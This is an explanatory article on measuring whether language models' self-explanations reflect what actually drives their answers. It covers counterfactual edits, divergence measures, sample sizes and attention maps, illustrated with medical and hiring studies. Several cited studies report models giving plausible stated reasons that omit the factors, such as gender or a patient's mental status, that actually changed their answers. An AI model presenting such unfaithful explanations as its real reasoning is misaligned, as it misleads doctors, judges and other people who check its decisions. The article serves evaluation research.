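# Evaluating how language models reach their predictions with counterfactual tests and attention maps

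## What these measures test and which question each one answers

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it piece by piece. Developers and users mostly judge it by accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't show how the model arrived at an answer, and two families of measures are meant to show this. Counterfactual tests change something in the input and check whether the answer, and the model's own explanation of it, respond as they should. Attention-based measures examine the numbers the model uses to combine information from different parts of its input.

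In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models to judge whether patients have heart disease from short descriptions, such as a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain unrelated to angina, a flat ST segment on his heart tracing, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. Their opening illustration compares two patients who differ only in age. The model gives them different answers, so age affected its judgment, and a good explanation should mention it. If the explanation mentions only chest pain and the ST segment, a doctor who reads it will misunderstand how the model reached its answer, and nothing in it will show her that age mattered.

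### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy score would not reveal this, because both answers may be correct: the older man may have heart disease and the younger one may not. Another model that actually relied on the chest pain and the ST segment could get the same score. The two models would give different answers only for patients who don't fit the age pattern, and a test set may contain very few of them.

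In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) compare a model that answers correctly for the wrong reason to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does fine in the exam until a case depends on an ECG finding. To test whether models' answers depend on the reasons they give, the researchers gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower when the model had been right (21.2%) than when it had been wrong (39.8%).

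Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models take shortcuts and then give plausible explanations afterwards. That may be part of it, but there are simpler explanations. Exam cases often contain several clues that point to the same answer, so a model can use one clue and still reach that answer from the others when it is removed. A model that is close to guessing can also change its answer after any small edit, or with no edit at all. On the questions where MedGemma, Google's medical model, was least consistent across repeated runs, the answer changed after 90% of removals (there can't have been many such questions, since its average consistency was 0.96). That looks more like random variation than careful use of evidence. Either way, a high accuracy score is little help in predicting how a model will react when the evidence changes.

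In *Beyond Accuracy*, the same three researchers, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of an otherwise identical case. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the answer the model gave without the phrase. MedGemma, the most accurate of the six models at 87.1%, still changed 16.0% of its answers. Where the case did not already open with an age, the software inserted 45, even in front of a case about a newborn, so some of the changes were probably due to a muddled question rather than to race or sex.

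### Tokens, samples and counterfactual inputs

A language model can answer the same question differently on different tries because of how it produces text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The model therefore has an answer distribution, such as "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. An evaluator who can't see the probabilities has to ask the question many times and count the answers. Fifty tries will estimate that 80% to within about 11 percentage points either way, which is enough to detect a large shift but not a small one.

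A hiring example shows why the distribution of answers matters. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, giving a short description of each candidate's character and skills. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If gender were irrelevant, the model should still have favored the 26-year-old. Instead, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, up from 26%. A single answer to each version could easily have missed this, since the model sometimes picked the man.

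This example illustrates most of the vocabulary of counterfactual testing. The swapped question is a *counterfactual input*, a copy of the original in which the evaluator has changed one or more chosen things to see whether the answer changes. Gender is a *concept*, a meaningful element of the input rather than a single word. To change it, Matton and colleagues had to alter "man", "woman" and every matching pronoun. The concept's *causal effect* is how far the answer distribution moves when the concept changes, which here was 44 percentage points. The model's stated reasons are its *self-explanation*. These explanations cited traits and skills in most trials, age in most trials, and gender in none.

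A model generates its self-explanation token by token, by the same process that generates its answer. Nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons match the computation that produced the answer. They often do match, but evaluators have to check whether they do.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

These measures are meant to test *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation reflects what drove the model's answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. They illustrated the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst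 outcome in that case, because the judge would at least distrust an obviously bad one.

Experts who read a model's explanations can grade their plausibility but not their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing a model's highlighted words with those that human annotators marked as the right evidence also measures plausibility, because it shows whether the model's evidence resembles what a person would have used. If a model reached a wrong answer through a faulty process, an explanation that exposes that process should get a high faithfulness score.

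An explanation can also improve users' decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. The system is contrived, but the same reasoning applies to milder versions. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes a related problem. When a highlighted image looks wrong to a viewer, the model may have used the wrong part of the image, or the explanation method may have misreported a model that used the right part. The viewer can't tell which from the image alone. The review also cites evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation,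 often without examining the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of input.

Knowing what a model based its decision on is particularly important in medicine and law, because people in both fields must be able to check, contest or override the decision. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a suggested diagnosis needs to know whether the model took account of the one finding she considers decisive. A person contesting a decision will argue against the reasons given for it, but if the model didn't rely on those reasons, he could refute them all and the model would still have produced the same result. Regulators have an interest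 too. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a "right to explanation" to the European Union's data protection regulation, though what the law requires is a separate question.

### How attention works

Counterfactual tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, while attention-based measures use its internal computations. Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector many times before making a prediction. Attention is the step that updates one token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors.

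It works like this. From each token's vector the model computes three more vectors, the query, the key and the value. To update the current token, the model multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on. Each multiplication (a dot product) yields one score, and a higher score means a closer match. The model divides the scores by a constant to keep them from growing too large, then applies a function called softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the *attention weights*. Finally the model multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, and with dₖ for the length of a key vector, Vaswani and colleagues write the whole step as:

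Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. Suppose the current token can draw on three tokens, "68", "chest" and "the", with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of what the current token receives at this step therefore comes from "68", the patient's age.

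In a model that generates text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

That is one *head*. A transformer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values, so that different heads can capture different relationships in the text. A set of heads and a small network that processes each token separately make up a *layer*, and the layers form a stack. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each of six layers, which is small by present standards. Even a text generator of that size would produce 20,100 attention weights per head for a patient description of 200 tokens, and about 965,000 across all 48 heads, which is too many for anyone to read. Evaluators therefore combine the weights over heads and layers and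 show the result as colour or shading over the text, which gives an *attention map*.

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could, as a side benefit, make models easier to interpret. Attention maps are appealing because they show values from inside the model, rather than the model's written explanation of itself. But an attention weight is the share of a value vector that one head takes in at one step, and a great deal of computation follows before the answer. Researchers have disputed for years whether the map shows what drove that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any such map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and testing that claim.

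### Choosing a question, and the access it needs

Evaluators first choose which question to ask, and that largely determines the kind of measure and how much access to the model they need. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access lets the evaluator see all the activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and change them. The paper is about testing for dangerous capabilities, but its levels apply equally well here.

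| Question | Kind of measure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does this factor change the answer? | Counterfactual inputs, scored by flip rate (the share of edited inputs on which the answer changes) or by causal effect | Answers only; token probabilities make the measurement finer |
| Do the stated reasons match the factors that do? | Comparison of the concepts in the self-explanation with their measured causal effects | Answers and self-explanations only |
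| Does the explanation let someone predict the model? | Simulatability: how well an observer who has the explanation predicts answers to related inputs | Answers and self-explanations only, plus a person or second model as observer |
| Does the highlighted text matter to the answer? | An attention map or other attribution (a score for each part of the input), followed by a test that removes the highlighted text | Weights and activations to draw the map; answers or token probabilities to test it |

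These questions can have different answers for the same model. On one MedQA case, about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Matton and colleagues found that the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest causal effect on the answers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's explanations never mentioned her mental status but always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. Mental status is a reasonable thing for a model to use, so an evaluator who tested only whether it changes the answer would have seen no problem and missed the mismatch between the effects and the explanations.

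Testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's other answers can expose a different kind of fault. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model's answer was to go straight on, and its explanation was that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. An observer who believed this would expect the same answer with the genders reversed, but the model's answer was then to swerve. If a model's answers vary from one try to the next, though, even a faithful explanation won't let an observer predict all of them.

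The table includes token probabilities because they show changes that don't appear in the final answers. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, from case descriptions. Qwen's margin in favour of that diagnosis fell by 9.50, but it remained the model's top diagnosis. BioMistral's margin fell by 6.13, and its top diagnosis changed. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would have concluded that family history affected BioMistral and not Qwen, even though Qwen's margin fell more.

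Evaluators often can't get those probabilities. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access is typical of current third-party evaluations. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts lists token log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message to the same effect. Evaluators can instead sample answers repeatedly, which works but takes more queries and makes small effects harder to detect.

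An evaluator can't draw an attention map through an interface that returns only text, because no amount of sampling will recover the attention weights. The evaluator needs a model whose weights are open to download, or a special arrangement with the developer. A map drawn from an open model of similar size would describe only that open model.

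## Building counterfactual inputs and measuring their effect

Most of the difficulty in a counterfactual test comes from editing the input. If the edit changes more than the evaluator intended or makes the input nonsensical, the model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. The evaluator also has to distinguish changes caused by the edit from ordinary variation between runs.

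### Ways to make an edit

The easiest edit is to insert a random word. A program can add "suddenly" or "blue" to thousands of questions without analyzing their meaning, and if an answer then changes, a faithful explanation should mention the new word. Matton and colleagues raise two objections to a 2023 test by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues that edits single tokens. Models tend to explain their answers in terms of concepts, such as a patient's age, rather than single words. The test also grades the model's explanation for the edited question, which may reveal little about its explanation for the original. Inserted text is more useful as a control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) put "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of medical questions to measure how much an irrelevant addition changes the answers.

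Deleting text is almost as cheap, and it can target evidence that matters. For *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), a set of 2,000 medical questions, board-certified physicians marked the shortest phrases that decide each case, such as "left clavicle crepitus" (a grating feel over the collarbone), so that the researchers could delete exactly those. The trouble is that the rest of the text often gives the deleted fact away. In the MedQA case about the cheerleader, an edit can remove the statement that she is anorexic, but she still refuses hospital meals and still calls herself fat. A model can work out the diagnosis from that, so the deletion makes the concept look less important than it is. (Evaluators face the same choice between deletion and replacement when they test highlighted text.)

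Many recent studies use a second language model to edit the input. Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, about ten per MedQA question, and to rewrite the question once for every concept. The rewrite either *removes* the concept, so that a reader can't tell its value, or *replaces* it with another value. Replacement works better when one fact can be inferred from another. For example, if a text says that a man is White, the model has less reason to infer his race from his name. But the evaluator has to know what the new value means. The researchers used only removal for the medical questions because they found it hard to judge, for instance, whether a change in ejection fraction from 30% to 35% should matter (ejection fraction is the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat).

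The instruction to the second model can be short or detailed. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) used a single sentence asking the model to swap the gender and change nothing else. The prompt in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tells the model to swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", nouns such as "mother" and "husband", and the Reddit shorthand 28F. The detailed prompt is safer, but taking values from structured records, where they exist, is safer still. For *DeVisE* (2025), researchers changed one variable at a time in patient notes and produced 166,731 edited notes. They checked the data by hand and found errors in about 5% of the vital signs that a language model had extracted, which they corrected. They found no errors in the demographic details, which came from database fields.

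Instead of editing the original, an evaluator can also look for a real neighbour, an existing case that resembles it except for the concept in question. Nobody has altered the neighbour's text, so the evaluator doesn't need to check that it reads naturally. But two real patients who differ in age will usually differ in other ways too, and a small dataset may not contain a close match.

### Pairs from a known causal model

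None of these methods reveals the concept's true effect, so the evaluator can't tell how accurately the edit measures it. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating the texts from rules they had written.

The rules form a structural causal model, a diagram of which concepts influence which others, with an equation for each concept. In the model of job applications, gender affects the applicant's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. A program computes a value for each concept from its equation plus some random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text of about 300 words that expresses those values, following a template (an outline taken from a real text) and a persona with a few personal details. To make the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise, template and persona, sets one concept to a new value, recalculates every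 concept that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of tokens, so any difference between the two texts comes from the change to that concept.

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | How likely the nurse is to experience violence at work | 1,317 |
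| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | The disease | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Whether the applicant is weak, qualified or outstanding | 998 |

Changing the gender in these pairs can also change the education. Matton and colleagues instead hold everything else in the question fixed. The first approach measures a concept's total effect and the second measures its direct effect, and these two effects can differ a great deal. An employer who wants to know whether a model reacts to the word "she" on an otherwise identical CV needs to measure the direct effect.

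Toker and colleagues used the pairs to grade methods that explain a model by scoring its concepts. Such scores come on arbitrary scales, so the researchers proposed a metric that looks only at their order, called *order-faithfulness*. Take two changes, c₁ and c₂, to the same text. Let E be the measured change in the probability of one answer, and M the explanation method's score. The explanation is right about this pair if

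sign(E(c₁) − E(c₂)) = sign(M(c₁) − M(c₂))

Suppose changing an applicant's education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.30 and changing her race raises it by 0.05. A method that scores the two changes 8 and 2 ranks them correctly, and so does one that scores them 0.9 and 0.8. Order-faithfulness is the share of correct comparisons, averaged over all answers, texts and pairs of changes. A method that ranked changes at random would get about 0.5.

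The best method, which searched for real neighbours and judged similarity with a small model trained on the same prediction task, averaged 0.74. Counterfactuals written by a language model averaged 0.49, no better than random order. On an older benchmark of restaurant reviews, model-written edits had ranked ahead of neighbours. Toker and colleagues suggest that this was because people had written the reference edits there, and language models are good at imitating how people edit. In the new benchmark, the reference follows the causal model's equations. The prompt allowed the language model to adjust the concepts that depend on the edited one, but it presumably had to guess how far, while the neighbours came from the same generator as the reference. The result is therefore evidence that model-written edits estimate total effects poorly, but much weaker evidence about whether they can isolate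 a direct effect.

Even the neighbour search did best on DeBERTa (0.88), a small classifier trained on the generated data. It did worse on GPT-4o (0.70), which is closer to the models people use.

The pairs also show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues conclude that models they hadn't trained on the data, such as GPT-4o, react little to demographic concepts, and think safety training is the likely reason. In CV screening, changing age moved GPT-4o's probabilities by a total of 0.355, compared with a true effect of 0.913. But in the workplace violence data, GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than any other model they tested (0.724, compared with a true effect of 0.484). Low sensitivity also need not come from safety training, because a model that wasn't trained on the invented rules can't be expected to follow them.

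### Checking the edit

However a counterfactual input is made, the evaluator should confirm that only the intended thing changed, that the text still reads naturally, and that the case still makes sense. The evaluator should also know in advance whether the correct answer should change.

Matton and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's edits for each of two tasks and found errors in 6% of those for a social bias test and 10% of those for MedQA. Some edits changed more than they should have. When GPT-4o swapped the races of a Black man and a White woman, it also swapped their genders, and when it removed a patient's vital signs, it also removed his body mass index. Other edits were incomplete. One deleted the word "man" from a case but left "he" and "his" throughout. Because those pronouns still reveal the patient's sex, a model that relies heavily on it would appear to ignore it.

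Names cause a related problem. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, the main edit changes a patient's gender and first name together, so a shift in the model's output could come from either. The researchers therefore also made one version that changes only the gender ("Keisha, 59-year-old male") and another that changes only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah.

Purkayastha and colleagues put a fixed demographic phrase in front of their cases without checking that the result made sense. One edited case introduces a 45-year-old white man and then continues with the original opening, "a 25-year-old woman comes to the physician". The woman has painful double vision when she looks sideways. MedGemma's answer to the original case changed under four of the six phrases. An automated judge attributed the change under "white male" to a possible stereotype about white men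 and tumours. A simpler explanation is that the edited text no longer made clear who the patient was or how old. The model's reasoning on the original case had mentioned that she was a young adult, which would not be true of a 45-year-old. Another item, a question about the statistics of a follow-up study, has no patient, but the software still put "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of it. MedGemma gave the same answer under all six phrases, and the item counted as evidence of robustness.

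Deletions can be just as incoherent. In one MedQA case, GPT-4o removed the ultrasound finding of a pelvic mass but left the question asking what kind of cell "this adnexal mass" came from. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag edits that made no sense, but it rarely did, and some of its warnings were false alarms. Some cases should not be gender-swapped at all. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded 22 cases from its swaps, including pregnancies and prostate or ovarian complaints.

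It is easiest to tell whether an edit should change the correct answer when that answer follows from arithmetic. Purkayastha and colleagues asked models to make the smallest realistic change that would make a different answer correct. In a question about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, MedGemma raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg. This doubles the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, so a model that kept its old answer would be wrong. In a case about a young man whose bowel disease looked like Crohn's, GPT-4o mini changed the patient's sex to female, which shouldn't have changed the answer and didn't. For most edits to medical cases, the correct result is less clear, and a clinician has to judge it. Of the 900 edits that the six models proposed, only 228 passed the researchers' automated checks. No clinician reviewed the edits, so in the 385 cases where the answer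 stayed the same, the edit may have been too weak or the model may have failed to respond to a good one.

### Measuring the change

The *flip rate*, the share of edited inputs on which the answer changes, is easy to understand and needs only one answer per version. But if a model says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, two answers to the same unedited input will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An evaluator can reduce this noise by taking the most common of several answers, but will then miss any shift that doesn't change the most common answer. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85, as in an example from Yang and colleagues, the flip rate stays at zero.

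Two other measures compare whole answer distributions. Write P for the distribution after the edit and Q for the one before, with k running over the possible answers. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* weights the logarithm of each ratio by the new probability:

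D(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) ln(P(k) / Q(k))

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

In the nurse-hiring example of Matton and colleagues, swapping the genders raised the share of trials in which GPT-3.5 chose Candidate A, the 54-year-old, from 26% to 70%. That gives

TV = ½ (|0.70 − 0.26| + |0.30 − 0.74|) = 0.44

D = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.693 − 0.271 ≈ 0.42 nats

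With only two possible answers, the total variation distance is the 44-point shift in A's share. The divergence is harder to picture, but it gives more weight to answers that used to be rare. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% both have a total variation of 0.04, but the divergence is about 13 times larger for the first. That can be useful in triage, where it matters if a model that used to send 1 in 100 such patients home now sends 5.

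The divergence has two practical drawbacks. It becomes infinite if the model gives an answer after the edit that it never gave before, which happens easily in small samples. It also depends on which distribution comes first. Matton and colleagues put the edited question first. Yang and colleagues put the original first, which would give 0.41 instead of 0.42 in the nurse example. Yang and colleagues also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

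These figures are estimates from 100 answers per version. The standard error of the 44-point difference is

√(0.26 × 0.74/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) ≈ 0.063

so the 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.32 to 0.56. For the divergence the same kind of approximation gives a much wider interval, roughly 0.16 to 0.68.

Even the lower end of the interval is a large effect. Averaged over the two versions, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 72% of the time and the 26-year-old 52% of the time, so the candidates' ages, skills and order on the page had almost no net effect. But the interval covers only random variation in the model's answers to this one question, which the researchers wrote to bring out bias. They also discarded replies in which the model refused to choose and kept sampling until they had 100 clear choices, so these numbers wouldn't show whether the swap made the model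 refuse more often.

### Noise, paraphrases and sample size

An evaluator can estimate how much of a shift is noise by sampling the unedited prompt twice and computing the same measure between the two batches. For the nurse question, two batches of 100 answers would differ by about 0.05 on average, and by more than 0.12 only one time in twenty. Two batches of ten would differ by about 0.16 on average, and one time in twenty by more than about 0.38, which is nearly as large as the 0.44 shift that the swap produced.

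*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) treats measuring an edit's effect as a statistical test of whether the edit changed the distribution of outputs, because comparing two individual outputs can't show this. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to free text. Its method turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and estimates how far the edit moved the outputs and how likely a move that large would be by chance.

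Resampling doesn't solve every problem, because a model may react to any change of wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence in each case, it changed 14.1%. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. They argue that every edit is a *compound treatment* because it changes both the concept and particular words, and the model may be responding to the words. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens, since the flip rate (the share of answers that change) rises with the amount of rewording. On one triage question, it rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when they changed 60%.

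They then reanalyzed the MedPerturb data, where the original study had found that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than doctors'. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The method can detect an effect when there is one, since swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers to the question "Is this patient male?"

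This casts doubt on many published flip rates. The 20.3% that Purkayastha and colleagues report for their demographic phrases has no paraphrase baseline, and some of those answers would have changed anyway because the software sampled them at a temperature of 0.7. But a flip rate no higher than the baseline doesn't show that gender has no effect. Yang and colleagues had only 100 cases in the MedPerturb analysis, and they acknowledge that a paraphrase of a medical case can change its meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too high. Flip rates also don't measure direction. If paraphrases flip 14% of answers at random and a gender swap flips 14%, always towards less care for women, the flip rates are equal but only the gender swap shows a bias. For such cases the researchers estimate the average shift in one direction. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, whether short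 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a clear and consistent effect, although the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the baseline.

The number of samples needed depends on the smallest shift the evaluator wants to detect. The table gives the approximate number of answers needed per version to detect a shift 80% of the time when answers are split almost evenly, which requires the most samples. The last column is for an evaluator who runs twelve such tests and corrects for multiple comparisons.

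| True shift | Answers per version, one test | Answers per version, twelve tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 16 | 28 |
| 30 points | 44 | 76 |
| 20 points | 98 | 170 |
| 10 points | 390 | 690 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,750 |

The correction is necessary because each test at the usual 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twelve needs a p-value below about 0.4%. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests on the MedPerturb data in groups of twelve. Without a correction, they could have expected about six false alarms even if no edit had any effect. With the correction, five tests were significant, none of them involving gender. All five were for the smaller model and an edit that made the patient's language more colourful.

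The number of samples needed grows quickly. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 answers for each of 30 MedQA questions and 314 edits of them, a total of 17,200 answers per model. To estimate effects more precisely from these answers, they fitted one statistical model to the whole dataset. It assumes that concepts of the same type, such as clinical tests, have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction, so data on one concept helps estimate the effects of others. As a result, the model may underestimate a concept's effect if it is unusually large for its type. Where token probabilities are available, an evaluator can avoid most of this work because one query gives the whole distribution over the answer options.

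### Letting an agent choose the edits

All of this requires the evaluator to already suspect a particular concept. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline for cases where nobody knows what to suspect. It samples 30 responses from the model under study to each of a set of prompts, which are mostly real user conversations. An investigator, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it writes a fixed yes-or-no question to test whether a response shows it. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt. After each edit, the model under study produces a new batch of responses, and another model applies the question to each one. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

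In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, a drop of 83 percentage points, give or take about 14. Gemma also made the mistake when the names were "upper" and "lower", but not when they were "multiplier" and "offset", so it had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of the arithmetic. Trying several names also partly answers the objection about compound treatments, since the effect depends on the meaning of the names and not on one particular wording.

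An agent that tries fifteen edits and reports the one with the largest effect will sometimes report a chance result. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. They drop everything in between. With 30 responses per version, chance alone will almost never produce a 50-point shift. The lower threshold is less reliable, because an edit with a true effect of 30 points would show a shift of 15 or less roughly one time in eight.

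Three filters follow. The first drops behaviours whose cause is too vague to state. The second has an agent redo each edit from a description of its purpose, and drops edits whose results don't reproduce. The third drops edits that changed more than one thing. The last two filters each removed about a tenth of the claims they checked. A behaviour with several interacting causes is unlikely to pass all three, so results on the remaining collection may not carry over to messier cases.

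An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. About half of that pays for the agent's experiments, and most of the rest pays for five scores from the judge, though the researchers think one score would probably have been enough. To produce training data, they also ran a cheaper version with 5 to 8 edits and 10 responses per batch, which cost about $0.90 per investigation.

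## Comparing the model's stated reasons with the measured effects

After finding which parts of the input change a model's answer, an evaluator checks whether the model's explanations mention those parts. Researchers score this comparison in several ways, and the choice of score can affect which model looks more faithful.

### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest test. The researchers inserted a word or short phrase into a question. If the answer changed and the new explanation didn't contain the inserted text, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit playing in a symphony and judges the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answers that the text neither supports nor contradicts the statement. When they add "blue" before "suit",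 the answer changes to "contradiction", which is sensible because the man's suit is black. But the explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

The models were versions of T5-base, a small language model, trained on human-written explanations. For each question, the researchers tried up to 32 insertions, half of them random adjectives and adverbs and half written by a second model trained to change the answer. In the worst results on the three datasets, 37%, 52% and 59% of questions had at least one insertion that changed the answer but was not mentioned in the explanation. Trying more insertions can raise these figures, because each one is another chance to find such a case. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

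The test is easy to run, and researchers have kept using it. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has GPT write the inserted adjectives and adverbs, then checks by string matching whether the explanation contains them. An explanation with "navy" instead of "blue" would fail this check. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 cases and found no paraphrases, but a more fluent model presumably paraphrases more than T5-base did.

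*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identified two more serious flaws. A model that repeats the whole question as its explanation gets a perfect score, because that explanation always includes the inserted word. The test also detects only changes in the top answer. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can therefore count as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

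### Correlating the shift with the mention

Siegel and colleagues proposed the *correlational counterfactual test* (CCT) instead. For each insertion, the evaluator records the total variation distance between the answer distributions before and after, and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is the correlation between the two over many insertions. Since a mention is a yes-or-no matter, the formula reduces to a comparison of averages:

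CCT = (T₁ − T₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here T₁ is the average shift for insertions that the explanations mention, T₀ is the average for those they don't, s is the standard deviation of all the shifts, and p is the share of insertions mentioned. Suppose the explanations mention 20% of insertions, the average shift is 0.30 for those and 0.05 for the rest, and the standard deviation is 0.20. The score is then 0.25/0.20 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.50. If the explanations mentioned words regardless of their effect, T₁ and T₀ would be about equal and the score would be near zero. Repeating the whole question in the explanation no longer improves the score, because it leaves no unmentioned words to compare with.

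The two tests can give opposite rankings. Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, left out the decisive word in 24.1% of cases on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and in 29.3% on e-SNLI, the task with the man in the suit. Its explanations were therefore more faithful on ECQA by the older test, but more faithful on e-SNLI by the correlation test, with correlations of 0.083 on ECQA and 0.411 on e-SNLI. Siegel and colleagues found that the ECQA explanations mentioned most inserted words, important or not, probably because they were long and repeated much of the question. The model was imitating examples in its prompt that human annotators had written, and the ECQA examples were thorough, so some of the difference may come from the annotators' style.

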